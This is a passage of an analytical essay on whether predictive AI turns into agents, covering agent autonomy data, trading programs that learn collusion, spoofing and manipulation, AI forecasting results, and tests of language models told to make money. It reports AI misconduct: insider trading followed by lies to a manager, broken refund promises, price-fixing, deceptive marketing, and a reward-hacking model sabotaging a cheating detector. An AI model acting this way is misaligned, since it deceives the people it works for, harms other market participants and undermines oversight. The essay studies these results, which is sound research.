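These results count against the idea that the recommender turns ordinary viewers into extremists. They do not settle whether it steers people towards watching more, which is what its training rewards. Someone can spend an extra hour a day on cooking videos without changing their politics. Google's researchers have since tried to reward effects over a much longer period. *Minmin Chen*, a Google Research page on Chen's work, describes a recommender that earns reward for behaviour associated with more frequent visits five months later.

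### From predicting text to working alone

Language models have moved further in the same direction. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned only to predict text, so a user who wanted a summary had to write something that a summary would naturally follow. ChatGPT, released in 2022, had also been trained by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers, and users could ask for a summary directly. Developers then began rewarding models for results that could be checked, such as code that passes its tests. They connected the models to tools and sold them as agents.

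Each change left the user with less to do. A programmer using a chatbot still has to copy its code into a file, run it and report any errors, whereas a programming agent does all three. The economic argument for agents predicts this shift, though developers kept the predictor and trained it further instead of replacing it. People have adopted these agents quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. Users of its programming agent, Claude Code, averaged 20 hours a week with it.

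People can use an agent heavily without leaving it to work alone for long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the growth was smooth and did not jump with each new model, Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious projects explain part of it. The longest stretches then became shorter as the number of users doubled, but the newsletter Latent Space noted a rebound when Anthropic released a new model, so the model's ability probably matters too.

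People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Selection may explain some of this difference, because people who dislike autonomous agents are less likely to keep using one.

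Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of these actions, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. These figures fit the prediction that firms will first hand over work they can undo.

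People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as a task gets longer. If each approval takes half a minute, a task with 200 steps needs 100 minutes of someone's attention. Human approval may therefore become rarest in the work that is hardest to check afterwards.

Trading cryptocurrencies for profit was among the most autonomous uses, averaging 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Claude assigned the scores, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real and had to judge each action in isolation. Coscia's fake orders would have looked harmless one at a time, so a low average risk for single trades is weak evidence about the risk of a long series. The data end in early 2026, and agents have become more capable since.

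### Forecasters that do their own research

Companies that sell forecasts have also turned their predictors into agents. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose model inside a scaffold. The scaffold guides the model through a long research process, gives it tools and includes advice on when to create subagents. Each subagent is a further run of a model that investigates part of the question.

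In a test described in the essay, a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch estimated how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and one line of research had led it to air-cleaning standards. After five minutes it answered 7 per cent and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A person would have needed far longer to read that many sources. A rival system answered 8.8 per cent and a human expert said 5 to 10, though this agreement does not establish that any of the answers is right.

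Metaculus, a forecasting website, estimated that a model with a good scaffold forecasts about as well as a model without one will nine months later. Models without scaffolds were gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, so a good scaffold adds roughly eight points. The estimate was about nine months old when Astral Codex Ten reported it in mid-2026, and several people in the field thought it was too low.

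This is fairly strong evidence that agency improves forecasts enough to matter commercially. A company that refused to let its model direct its own research would be nine months behind a rival that allowed it, even if both used the same model and neither let it trade. Waiting for better models would not close the gap if the rival adopted them too.

Letting a program act on its forecasts also pays, because it saves labour. A person who can beat a prediction market may need several hours to find a mispriced contract and several more to decide what to bet, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A program can bet on hundreds of markets a week, and some makers of AI forecasters already trade this way. When each bet earns little, paying someone to study and approve it could consume most of the profit.

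Products for ordinary investors have kept more human control. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers' AI agents trade on Kalshi, a large prediction market. The customer describes a strategy and the AI turns it into fixed rules (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). For example, a rule might buy a bond fund if Kalshi's odds of an interest-rate cut rise above 70 per cent. The customer must approve the rules, which then run as ordinary code, and the agent cannot trade outside them.

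Public's co-founder Leif Abraham argued that agents can watch markets while the customer is away and carry out strategies the customer could not manage by hand. This is the standard case for removing the person from each decision. Public does this for individual trades, but it asks the customer to approve the strategy. The rules do not adapt once they are running, so the code would keep buying even if the link between interest rates and the bond fund broke down.

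### Why some firms keep human approval

A firm should pay for human approval only where it prevents losses larger than its cost. Suppose a review takes two minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, or $2. If the program makes a mistake once in 1,000 actions and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, the review pays for itself only when an average mistake costs more than $4,000. A misdirected meeting reminder costs far less, while a wrong dose of a dangerous drug may cost far more. If the program improves to one mistake in 10,000, the threshold rises to $40,000. So as programs improve, firms have less reason to require approval, even where speed is unimportant, unless the remaining mistakes are much more expensive.

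Legal liability makes mistakes more expensive for the firms that make them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the compensation was only a few hundred dollars, and a firm facing occasional claims of that size would do better to pay them than to have staff read every message.

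Much larger losses in automated trading have led to demands for better automatic limits, not to a return to human approval of each trade. In 2012, Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. The American regulator fined the company for inadequate safeguards, and the industry kept trading automatically.

Airlines are better evidence that the economic pull towards autonomy is weak. Autopilots have flown aircraft for decades, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that human error now causes most accidents and doubts whether a human pilot makes a flight safer overall. Yet airlines still employ pilots. Passengers and regulators expect them, and a single failure can kill hundreds of people. Removing pilots would also not make flights any faster, so the argument from speed, which is powerful in trading, hardly applies.

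Even where people still have to approve a system's decisions, their approval may be a weak check. The essay says the US Air Force struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, and cites signs that the workload was leading overseers to approve decisions with little scrutiny. Surveys that count how many decisions have a person in the loop won't detect this. A manager who approves 500 trades an hour has about seven seconds for each and is unlikely to notice that one of them is part of a plan to mislead the market.

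### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be an experiment inside firms. Researchers could randomly assign teams using the same agent to approve every action, only the general rules, or nothing, then compare the teams' profits after losses, fines and compensation. The trial would have to be large, because the main argument for requiring approval is the risk of rare disasters. If a firm made a ruinous error once every 100 years on average, a one-year trial with 20 firms would have an 82 per cent chance of including none.

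Records of how firms use agents would help sooner, if they covered how much money agents control, how many of their actions are irreversible, and how long reviewers spend on each decision. If agents keep improving for several years and firms outside software still limit them to small, reversible tasks, the pull would be weaker than its proponents think. The case for a strong pull would be hard to dispute if firms give agents control of large sums, suffer a serious loss, and still do not go back to requiring approval for the agents' actions.

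YouTube could answer the narrower question about its own system by giving some users the old kind of predictor for a year and comparing how much they watched, what they watched and how satisfied they were with the same measures for other users. For a whole economy, the most useful measurement would be how much human work each additional agent still requires. In Sytsma's model, that figure is zero. A figure well above zero would bring the agent economy much closer to the tool economy.

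## Does rewarding profit teach systems to influence the world?

YouTube's older recommender only predicted what viewers would watch, but YouTube later rewarded its recommender for what viewers did over the next few hours. A trading firm makes a similar change when it rewards a predictive system for profit, because profit depends on what happens after each trade. The system may then learn to influence prices or events as well as predict them. It may also keep pursuing money, or keep habits it learned from doing so, when someone gives it unrelated work.

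People who think prediction alone can come to steer events expect that rewarding profit will teach a system to influence outcomes. The designers of goal-free predictors expect the same. People who think powerful AI can remain a set of tools can also accept this, but their view depends on the behaviour staying within the task, where budgets and monitors can catch it.

### Trading programs that learn not to compete

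Suppose a share trades at $100, and two trading programs correctly predict that tonight's news will make it worth $112. Every share they buy raises the price by one cent. If each buys 400 shares, the price rises to $108 and each makes $1,600. If each buys only 300, the price rises to $106 and each makes $1,800. But this is hard to sustain, because a program that bought 450 shares while the other bought 300 would make $2,025 and leave the other with $1,350. Competition should lead each program to buy 400 shares, because neither can then make more by changing its order alone.

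Two human traders would probably need an agreement to stay at 300. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether learning programs need one. In its simulated market, a new asset trades in every period, and two programs are given its exact value. A "noise trader" buys or sells a random amount. Other investors respond to the price but ignore information about the asset's value. A market maker sees the total of the programs' and the noise trader's orders, but not who placed each order, and then sets the price.

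Each program learns by Q-learning, the form of reinforcement learning that Krueger and colleagues used in their control experiment. It keeps a table with a row for every situation, defined by the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value, and a column for each of 15 order sizes. That makes 46,500 entries, each estimating how much an order will earn in the long run. After every trade, the program updates one entry:

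new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

The last term credits an order for the situation it leads to. The programs place random orders at first and gradually settle on whichever order has the highest estimate. They can't communicate, and they aren't told that they have a rival. For each market setting, the researchers ran 1,000 sessions and stopped each one only when both strategies had stayed the same for a million periods.

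Average profits were between the competitive level and what a perfect cartel would earn. They were highest when there was very little noise or a great deal of it, and the programs reached them in two different ways.

When there is little noise and many investors ignore the news, the last price is a fairly reliable sign of whether both programs kept their orders small. In the example, each would order 300 shares the day after the price stopped near $106, and 400 the day after it went clearly higher. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because a large price move triggers a period of fierce competition that punishes the program that caused it. The programs reach this strategy by trial and error. Large orders look best during the random phase, but once both programs place them regularly, profits fall, and so do the programs' estimates of what large orders earn. Occasional random orders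 then reveal that small ones earn more after a moderate price move. When both programs place small orders, prices move moderately again, so both keep placing small orders.

When there is a lot of noise, programs can infer too little from the price for this to work, and they keep their orders small because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose the noise trader buys or sells 1,000 shares at random, moving the price by $10. If two programs order 400 shares each, each loses $2,400 when the noise trader buys and makes $5,600 when it sells. If they order 300 shares each, each loses $1,200 or makes $4,800. A few unlucky rounds can push a program's estimate of the profit from the larger order below its estimate for the smaller one. The program then stops placing the larger order, so it never corrects the estimate. The effect of good luck doesn't last, because the program keeps placing the order and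 the estimate comes back down. Noise changes the profit on large orders more, so those are the orders that programs wrongly abandon.

This second route needs no strategic intent, since neither program monitors or punishes the other. Either could earn more by placing larger orders, and both profit only because they make the same mistake. The simulations support this explanation. Giving more weight to future profits strengthened the price-trigger strategy, as expected if the programs are giving up profit now to protect later profit, but it made little difference to collusion by mistake. Dou and colleagues call the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

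Other investors suffer the same harm either way. In the example, the price stops $6 short of the share's true value instead of $4. In the simulations, more collusion meant less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, meaning that trades moved prices more.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and, according to the Wharton paper itself, there was no agreement or intent. That is a fair point about language and perhaps about blame, but it matters more here whether the programs learned to influence anything. Those using a price trigger did, in a limited sense, because each program's order affects the price, the price affects the other's next order, and the training rewards that effect. Those that collude by mistake influence only what they would have influenced anyway.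 In both cases the programs move prices less than competitors would. The study is therefore strong evidence that rewarding profit can produce profitable habits that nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that it teaches programs to influence the world.

The learning was also slow, taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade per second, that is between eight months and about 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first. This avoids the long wait, but a strategy learned against one simulated rival may fail against a real one that learned differently.

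### From holding back to pushing prices

The same researchers then gave the programs the ability to plan. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) calls the earlier programs "reactive" because they only adjusted to past results, while the new ones anticipate how the market will develop. The new market also contains trend-followers, investors who buy whatever has been rising. Unlike the reactive programs, the planning programs respond to good news by buying together until the price overshoots. The trend-followers then buy too, and the programs sell to them as the price falls.

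Creating a bubble is harder to coordinate than restraint. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains that each program has an incentive to sell early once a large bubble has formed, and that if no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish one that didn't buy. The programs overcame both problems without communicating. This is the closest experimental match to the argument that a forecaster becomes a planner once it can compare the consequences of different trades. The programs were rewarded for profit throughout, but adding foresight turned them from restrained traders into ones that created bubbles.

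Single programs have learned to manipulate markets too. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) put a simple profit-maximising program into a simulated market, and it discovered spoofing, Coscia's trick of placing orders one means to cancel. Byrd had already trained a separate program to recognise spoofing. When he made that program's output part of the trader's reward, the trader stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have made by spoofing. The remedy worked for a kind of manipulation that Byrd could already describe, but it is less clear what a firm should do about kinds that nobody has described.

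A trading program can learn spoofing even if spoofing is not one of its listed actions. In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024) analysed a program that can place small orders, large orders or none, and is penalised for holding too many shares. If it has shares to sell, it can place a large buy order, which makes other traders expect a rise and buy sooner, so the program's next sell order is more likely to be filled. In Nasdaq data for Apple, a sell order had a 19 per cent chance of being filled within a second when buy orders dominated the market, and 10 per cent when sell orders did. The researchers proved that if waiting orders gain this kind of advantage, any program that reliably finds its best strategy will learn to spoof for some size of the penalty. The conditions held for all three companies they checked. They also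 proved that the incentive disappears as the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks to zero, because the program can then sell immediately at no extra cost.

Other experiments concern buying to inflate a price and then selling. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), a trained program did this about nine times in 2,000 simulated days. In each cycle it bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for another 38 by buying and selling at once, sold quietly for 130, and then waited for the market to settle. It made a profit in all 20 test runs, with an average return of 37.7 per cent over the whole period. The cycles depended on other traders following the herd and on the program's own effect on the price. They continued even when its simultaneous buying and selling no longer affected the price.

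Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, show that a learning program's profit from manipulating prices can depend on how volatile the market is. They simulated a market in which large orders move the price only slightly more than small ones. Buying 20 shares one at a time pushes the price about 15 times as far as a single order for 20, so a trader can profit by buying gradually and selling everything at once. After 500 practice runs, the program bought for 20 steps, sold on the last, and made money when prices were otherwise fairly calm. When the researchers made prices as volatile as Microsoft's shares had been in April 2018, they could not distinguish the program's profit from luck, nor the profit of a strategy they had calculated with full knowledge of the market.

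That program may also have had less to discover than the title suggests, because the training reward, as the paper defines it, credits it with the value of whatever it buys at each step. This encourages buying even without manipulation. When the researchers reversed the sign, the program sold first instead.

Programs can also influence traders through words. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a trading program with two controls. One set how many shares to buy or sell, and the other set the tone of social-media posts written by a language model, on a scale from −1 to 1. A second trader read the posts and bought when their tone was positive. The program had no information about what either control meant, and its only reward was the change in the value of its holdings. It earned 50 per cent more on average than an otherwise identical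 program that could not post, about $803 a session against $533, and did better on seven of nine securities.

The design is clever because nobody told the program that words could move prices. But the second trader followed the mood of the posts by a fixed rule and could not learn to distrust them. Byrd also tested the program only on the market records it had trained on. Profits typically varied by nearly $1,900 from one session to the next. With 180 sessions of each kind, the $270 difference is therefore only about 1.4 times the error expected from chance, if the sessions were independent. The result is suggestive, and a larger trial could easily confirm or overturn it.

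In all of these experiments, the researchers built or assumed a market in which manipulation was possible, so the results do not show how often it is possible in real markets. They do suggest that rewarding profit is enough to teach a program manipulation when manipulation is profitable and the program can discover it. The programs failed to learn manipulation, or failed to profit from it, when noise hid the gains, when they could not plan ahead, or when the reward penalised it.

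Evidence from live markets is scarce. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, found no study that recorded coordination between firms in a live market. It also cites experiments by the US Federal Reserve in which such agents followed other traders less than people did, which counts against the assumption that AI traders will all trade the same way.

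Until recently, many firms may not have trained programs this way. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagines a program called Flo that learns that unstable markets are profitable and so makes every shock worse. Hall stressed that nothing like Flo was visible in the market. He cited a survey by the Dutch regulator in which trading firms mostly used supervised learning, often simple statistical formulas, though most thought reinforcement learning was promising. These firms were training programs to make predictions and leaving the trading rules to people. By 2025, according to Dou and colleagues, American regulators had approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and leading hedge funds were adopting AI for trading.

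A program could also make a crisis worse without learning to manipulate anything. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) points out that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other. In a crash, whoever sells first gets the best price, so fast programs may all sell within minutes. This influence is large but incidental, since each program would get a better price if its sales didn't move the market.

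### What people do to win a bet

Prediction markets can reward traders for influencing an outcome as well as for predicting it. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet on hearing. He was apparently joking, but reading the list decided the bets.

In a much more serious case in March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck central Israel. Users of the betting site Polymarket had bet on whether Iran would strike that day, and those who had bet against it stood to win if the report changed. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes the death threats that followed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), at least one person offered Fabian a share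 of the profits, and millions of dollars may have depended on the report. Fabian briefly considered revising the report, then stood by it and went to the police.

The bettors could not undo a missile strike, so they used threats to try to change the report of it. A program rewarded for winning bets would have the same incentive, because the payout depends on the report and only indirectly on the event. It could act on that incentive only if it could send messages or payments, which many language-model agents can. The case doesn't show that a program would learn to do so, because the bettors already wanted money and knew what a threat was, and almost no one who bets on such markets makes threats.

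### Language models told to make money

The trading programs above start with no knowledge and learn from profit alone. Language models have already learned about fraud and price-fixing, and a user can tell them in one sentence to make money. Tests of these models measure how far they will go to achieve a goal someone has given them, not whether rewarding profit creates a goal.

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ran the best-known early test in 2023. They told GPT-4 that it was a stock trader at an invented firm. Its manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, and its own searches for good trades failed. Then a colleague passed on news of a secret merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of trading on inside information, but it made the trade in about three-quarters of runs and usually gave the manager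 a false reason afterwards. It did so less often when the researchers removed some of the pressure.

The prompt supplied the goal and the pressure, but nobody asked the model to break the rule or lie about it. That makes the result more interesting than simple obedience, though it comes from one carefully built scenario with an old model and no real money. GPT-4 also hadn't been trained on trading profits, so the study cannot show what such training does.

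Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has studied much longer tasks. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, and must find suppliers, order stock and set prices for a vending machine. When Backlund and Petersson introduced the test in February 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, but its runs varied widely. In one, it stopped trading, treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

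A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on a revised version that lasts a simulated year. Andon Labs reported that it promised a customer a refund but decided not to pay it, misled suppliers to get lower prices, and, in a version with rival machines, persuaded competitors to fix prices. Its instructions were to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. It also seemed at times to recognise that it was in a simulation, where lying to a supplier harms nobody. The test shows that a capable model will use dishonest methods when told that only money counts, which matters because some owners will give that instruction. It is weak evidence of what the model would do if asked to run the machine honestly.

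In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a model in charge of a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in spring 2025, the model was supposed to make a profit, but the shop lost money. The model gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes at a loss, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks worth about $15. For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Staff could still talk the model into bad deals, which Anthropic attributed partly to the model's training to be helpful.

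The models were told to make a profit in both the shop and the simulation, yet one gave money away and another cheated to keep it. The models, instructions and customers all differed, so the comparison proves little about any one cause. The results do fit Everitt and colleagues' finding that a prompt can give a model a goal, while training largely determines how hard the model pursues it. If so, training on profit could change how hard a model pursues profit even when the owner's instructions stay the same.

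### Training on sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025) tested this more directly in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small language models write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates, and social-media posts about news stories. Another language model played different audience members and chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the two writing models to produce more messages like those the audience preferred. In one method, the writing models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

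Success and dishonesty usually rose together. In the better result for each task, a 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

The researchers prompted the model to be honest, so the prompt cannot explain the change. This makes the study better evidence than the vending machine about what models learn when they are rewarded for success. The training method also resembles the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied. Each training step only taught the model to imitate text, but the researchers had selected that text for its effect on an audience. A company that trained its marketing model on last month's best-selling advertisements would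 be doing much the same.

The study has considerable weaknesses, however. Simulated customers never receive the product, so they cannot punish a seller who lied about it. An automated judge decided which messages were deceptive. The large percentage increases also start from a low base. For example, a rise from 2 posts in 100 to 6 would be an increase of 200 per cent. And a model may exaggerate more because exaggeration is common in persuasive writing, without representing sales as a goal.

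The closest evidence on whether such habits spread to unrelated work comes from programming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat and began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere.

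This suggests that what carries over to other tasks depends partly on how the model interprets its behaviour. By analogy, a trading model that learns to deceive against its instructions might become less trustworthy in general, while one that learns to trade well within the rules might not change at all. But cheating on a test differs from making a profit, and none of these studies trained a model on profit and then gave it unrelated work.

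### How to tell a goal from a habit

To find out whether a desire for profit has spread, researchers need a measure that does not simply count bad behaviour. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues asks how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal. With two equally available options, that assumption is worth 1 bit of information if the system always chooses as the goal predicts, and nothing if it chooses at random. For the mouse that heads for the cheese four times in five, it is worth

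1 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits.

Researchers could apply this measure to a model before and after training it on trading profits. They could ask the model to plan a conference and have it choose between pairs of equally good hotels, where one hotel in each pair pays the model's owner a commission. If the model chose that hotel half the time before the training and 80 per cent of the time afterwards, its measured goal-directedness towards the owner's profit would have risen from zero to 0.28 bits.

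The score depends on which goal the researchers test for. A model that always picked the first hotel on the list would appear to seek commissions if the hotels that pay them always came first, so researchers have to vary the order. The score also doesn't show whether the model would work to get a commission when nobody offers one. Everitt and colleagues' comparison of effort with ability is more useful for that, because it could show whether a profit-trained model puts more effort into a task when money is at stake than its abilities on other tasks would predict. They found no sign of a relentless drive in their published results, but they tested models in general use, so the results don't isolate the effect of profit.

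### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could divide identical copies of one capable language model into four groups. In the same simulated market, one group would learn to forecast from fixed records, another to forecast prices that its own forecasts affect, and a third to make a profit. A fourth would learn by reinforcement to succeed at an equally hard task unrelated to money, such as winning a strategy game. Without this group, researchers couldn't separate the effects of rewarding profit from those of reinforcement learning in general.

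The market should contain several ways to manipulate prices that the instructions don't mention, and other traders who can learn to resist manipulation. If the profit-trained copies found a way to manipulate prices, the researchers would block it and see whether the copies looked for another or stopped. Every copy would then do unrelated work under instructions that don't mention money, with occasional chances to make money at a user's expense.

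If ordinary copies took these chances 2 per cent of the time and profit-trained copies 5 per cent, such a test would need about 600 trials per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, since a single copy may develop the behaviour by accident. If the profit-trained copies manipulated the market but behaved normally elsewhere, firms could treat this as a market supervision problem. If the behaviour spread to other tasks, and spread further than in the copies that had learned a game, a firm could not safely move a successful trading model to other work.

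A simulation still cannot show how often real markets reward manipulation. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Regulators could supply this data by requiring firms to record which orders came from a learning program and what that program was rewarded for in training. Researchers could then check whether programs rewarded for profit cancel more large orders, or trade more often ahead of price reversals, than programs that use fixed rules to act on forecasts.

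## How much power could profits from prediction buy?

A program that has learned to move prices needs money to move them far. How much a firm could alter the world by reinvesting its trading profits therefore depends on how long those profits can compound. People who think trading and reinvestment make the whole arrangement an agent must assume that the compounding lasts until the firm is rich enough to change what it forecasts. The other views depend less on compounding. A newspaper's forecast can start a bank run even if the newspaper is nearly broke, and competition can replace tools with agents in firms that never become large.

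### How accurate AI forecasters have become

In mid-2025 the best human forecasters still clearly outperformed AI. Metaculus tests this by giving the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI forecasting programs (bots), then comparing the professionals as a team with the ten best bots as a team. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and p is the probability the professionals gave. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

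| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent bot forecast where the professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* showed that the bots had closed most of their gap with the professionals within a year. In December 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a remaining gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

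Bots have also reached the top of the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions a season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, ahead of a bot from the company Preseen. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that a bot called laertes led the summer contest on 20 August, and it was still first in the standings that FutureSearch (2026) listed that autumn. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning. But de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests.

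The claim that AI has caught up with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, rests mainly on a test called ForecastBench. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. Cassi AI's system was also one of the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

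The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on today's questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer systems and the superforecasters have not answered a single question in common. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in the 2024 test worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally work in teams, which are more accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right about the test. The Metaculus comparison also points to near-parity, and it avoids the main problem because both sides answered the same questions in the same season.

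To make money, however, a forecaster has to beat the market price, and matching an expert may not be enough. On ForecastBench's market questions, each system receives the current price and can score well by copying it. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown. By August 2026 ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of those with enough results had done worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably done better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. If all 527 had matched the price, about 26 would still have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck, so Dominus required stronger evidence.

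Other tests also fail to show AI systems beating the market. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, points out that Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster has been tested against live markets on only 64 questions, too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system that relied heavily on market prices predicted American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did.

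### What they have earned

Some AI forecasters have nevertheless made money. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, doubling the money about every 13 days. If prices were fair, at most one bettor in 57,000 would do that well by luck. Kalshi has enough customers that this could happen occasionally, but the founder's company, Preseen, also does well in tournaments, so skill is the more likely explanation.

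Another seven months at the same rate would have produced more than $100 billion. When Alexander asked whether that was possible, the founder said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and other people's AIs had started to compete for what was left. Kelly growth should end this way once a bettor is large compared with the market.

FutureSearch publishes its losses as well as its gains, which makes its record more informative. On 5 August 2025 its AI forecast the revenue, profit margin and shareholder payouts of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, through 2035. FutureSearch then simulated a portfolio that bet on the 51 companies that looked most undervalued and against 231 that looked overvalued.

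The early results were excellent. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reported that by May 2026 the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio (return divided by volatility) of 3.1 and was earning 21 per cent a year more than the market's movements could explain. By 10 August, according to FutureSearch (2026), the ratio had fallen to 1.45, slightly below the index's 1.51, and the unexplained return had fallen to 10.9 per cent. The portfolio had gained 27.5 per cent and the index 23.5 per cent, not counting dividends, commissions or the cost of borrowing shares to bet against. Given the reported volatility, chance could easily shift one year's unexplained return by 13 percentage points either way, so the 10.9 per cent is encouraging but compatible with no skill.

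FutureSearch's results on prediction markets were just as uneven. By 11 August a simulated Kalshi account had gained 49.8 per cent since February, while a simulated Polymarket account had lost 19.6 per cent since April. A real Kalshi account, opened in June with $100,000, was up 5.9 per cent, but none of its 70 open bets had settled.

A single bet can dominate such a record. FutureSearch's AI gave one candidate for mayor of Seoul an 87 per cent chance of winning when the market gave him 90 per cent. It therefore spent about $3,000 on contracts, at 10 cents each, that would pay $1 if he lost. He lost, and the bet made $26,609, three times as much as any other on the list. By the AI's own forecast, the expected profit was only about $890, so nearly all of the gain was luck, even though the bet may have been a good one.

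### Why large trades earn less

In many markets, researchers and traders have found that a large order moves the price by roughly

daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume).

If a share's price typically moves 2 per cent in a day, an order to buy 1 per cent of the day's volume raises it by about 0.2 per cent, and an order to buy 25 per cent raises it by about 1 per cent. The second order is 25 times as large and moves the price five times as far, so the price movement costs the buyer about 125 times as much in total.

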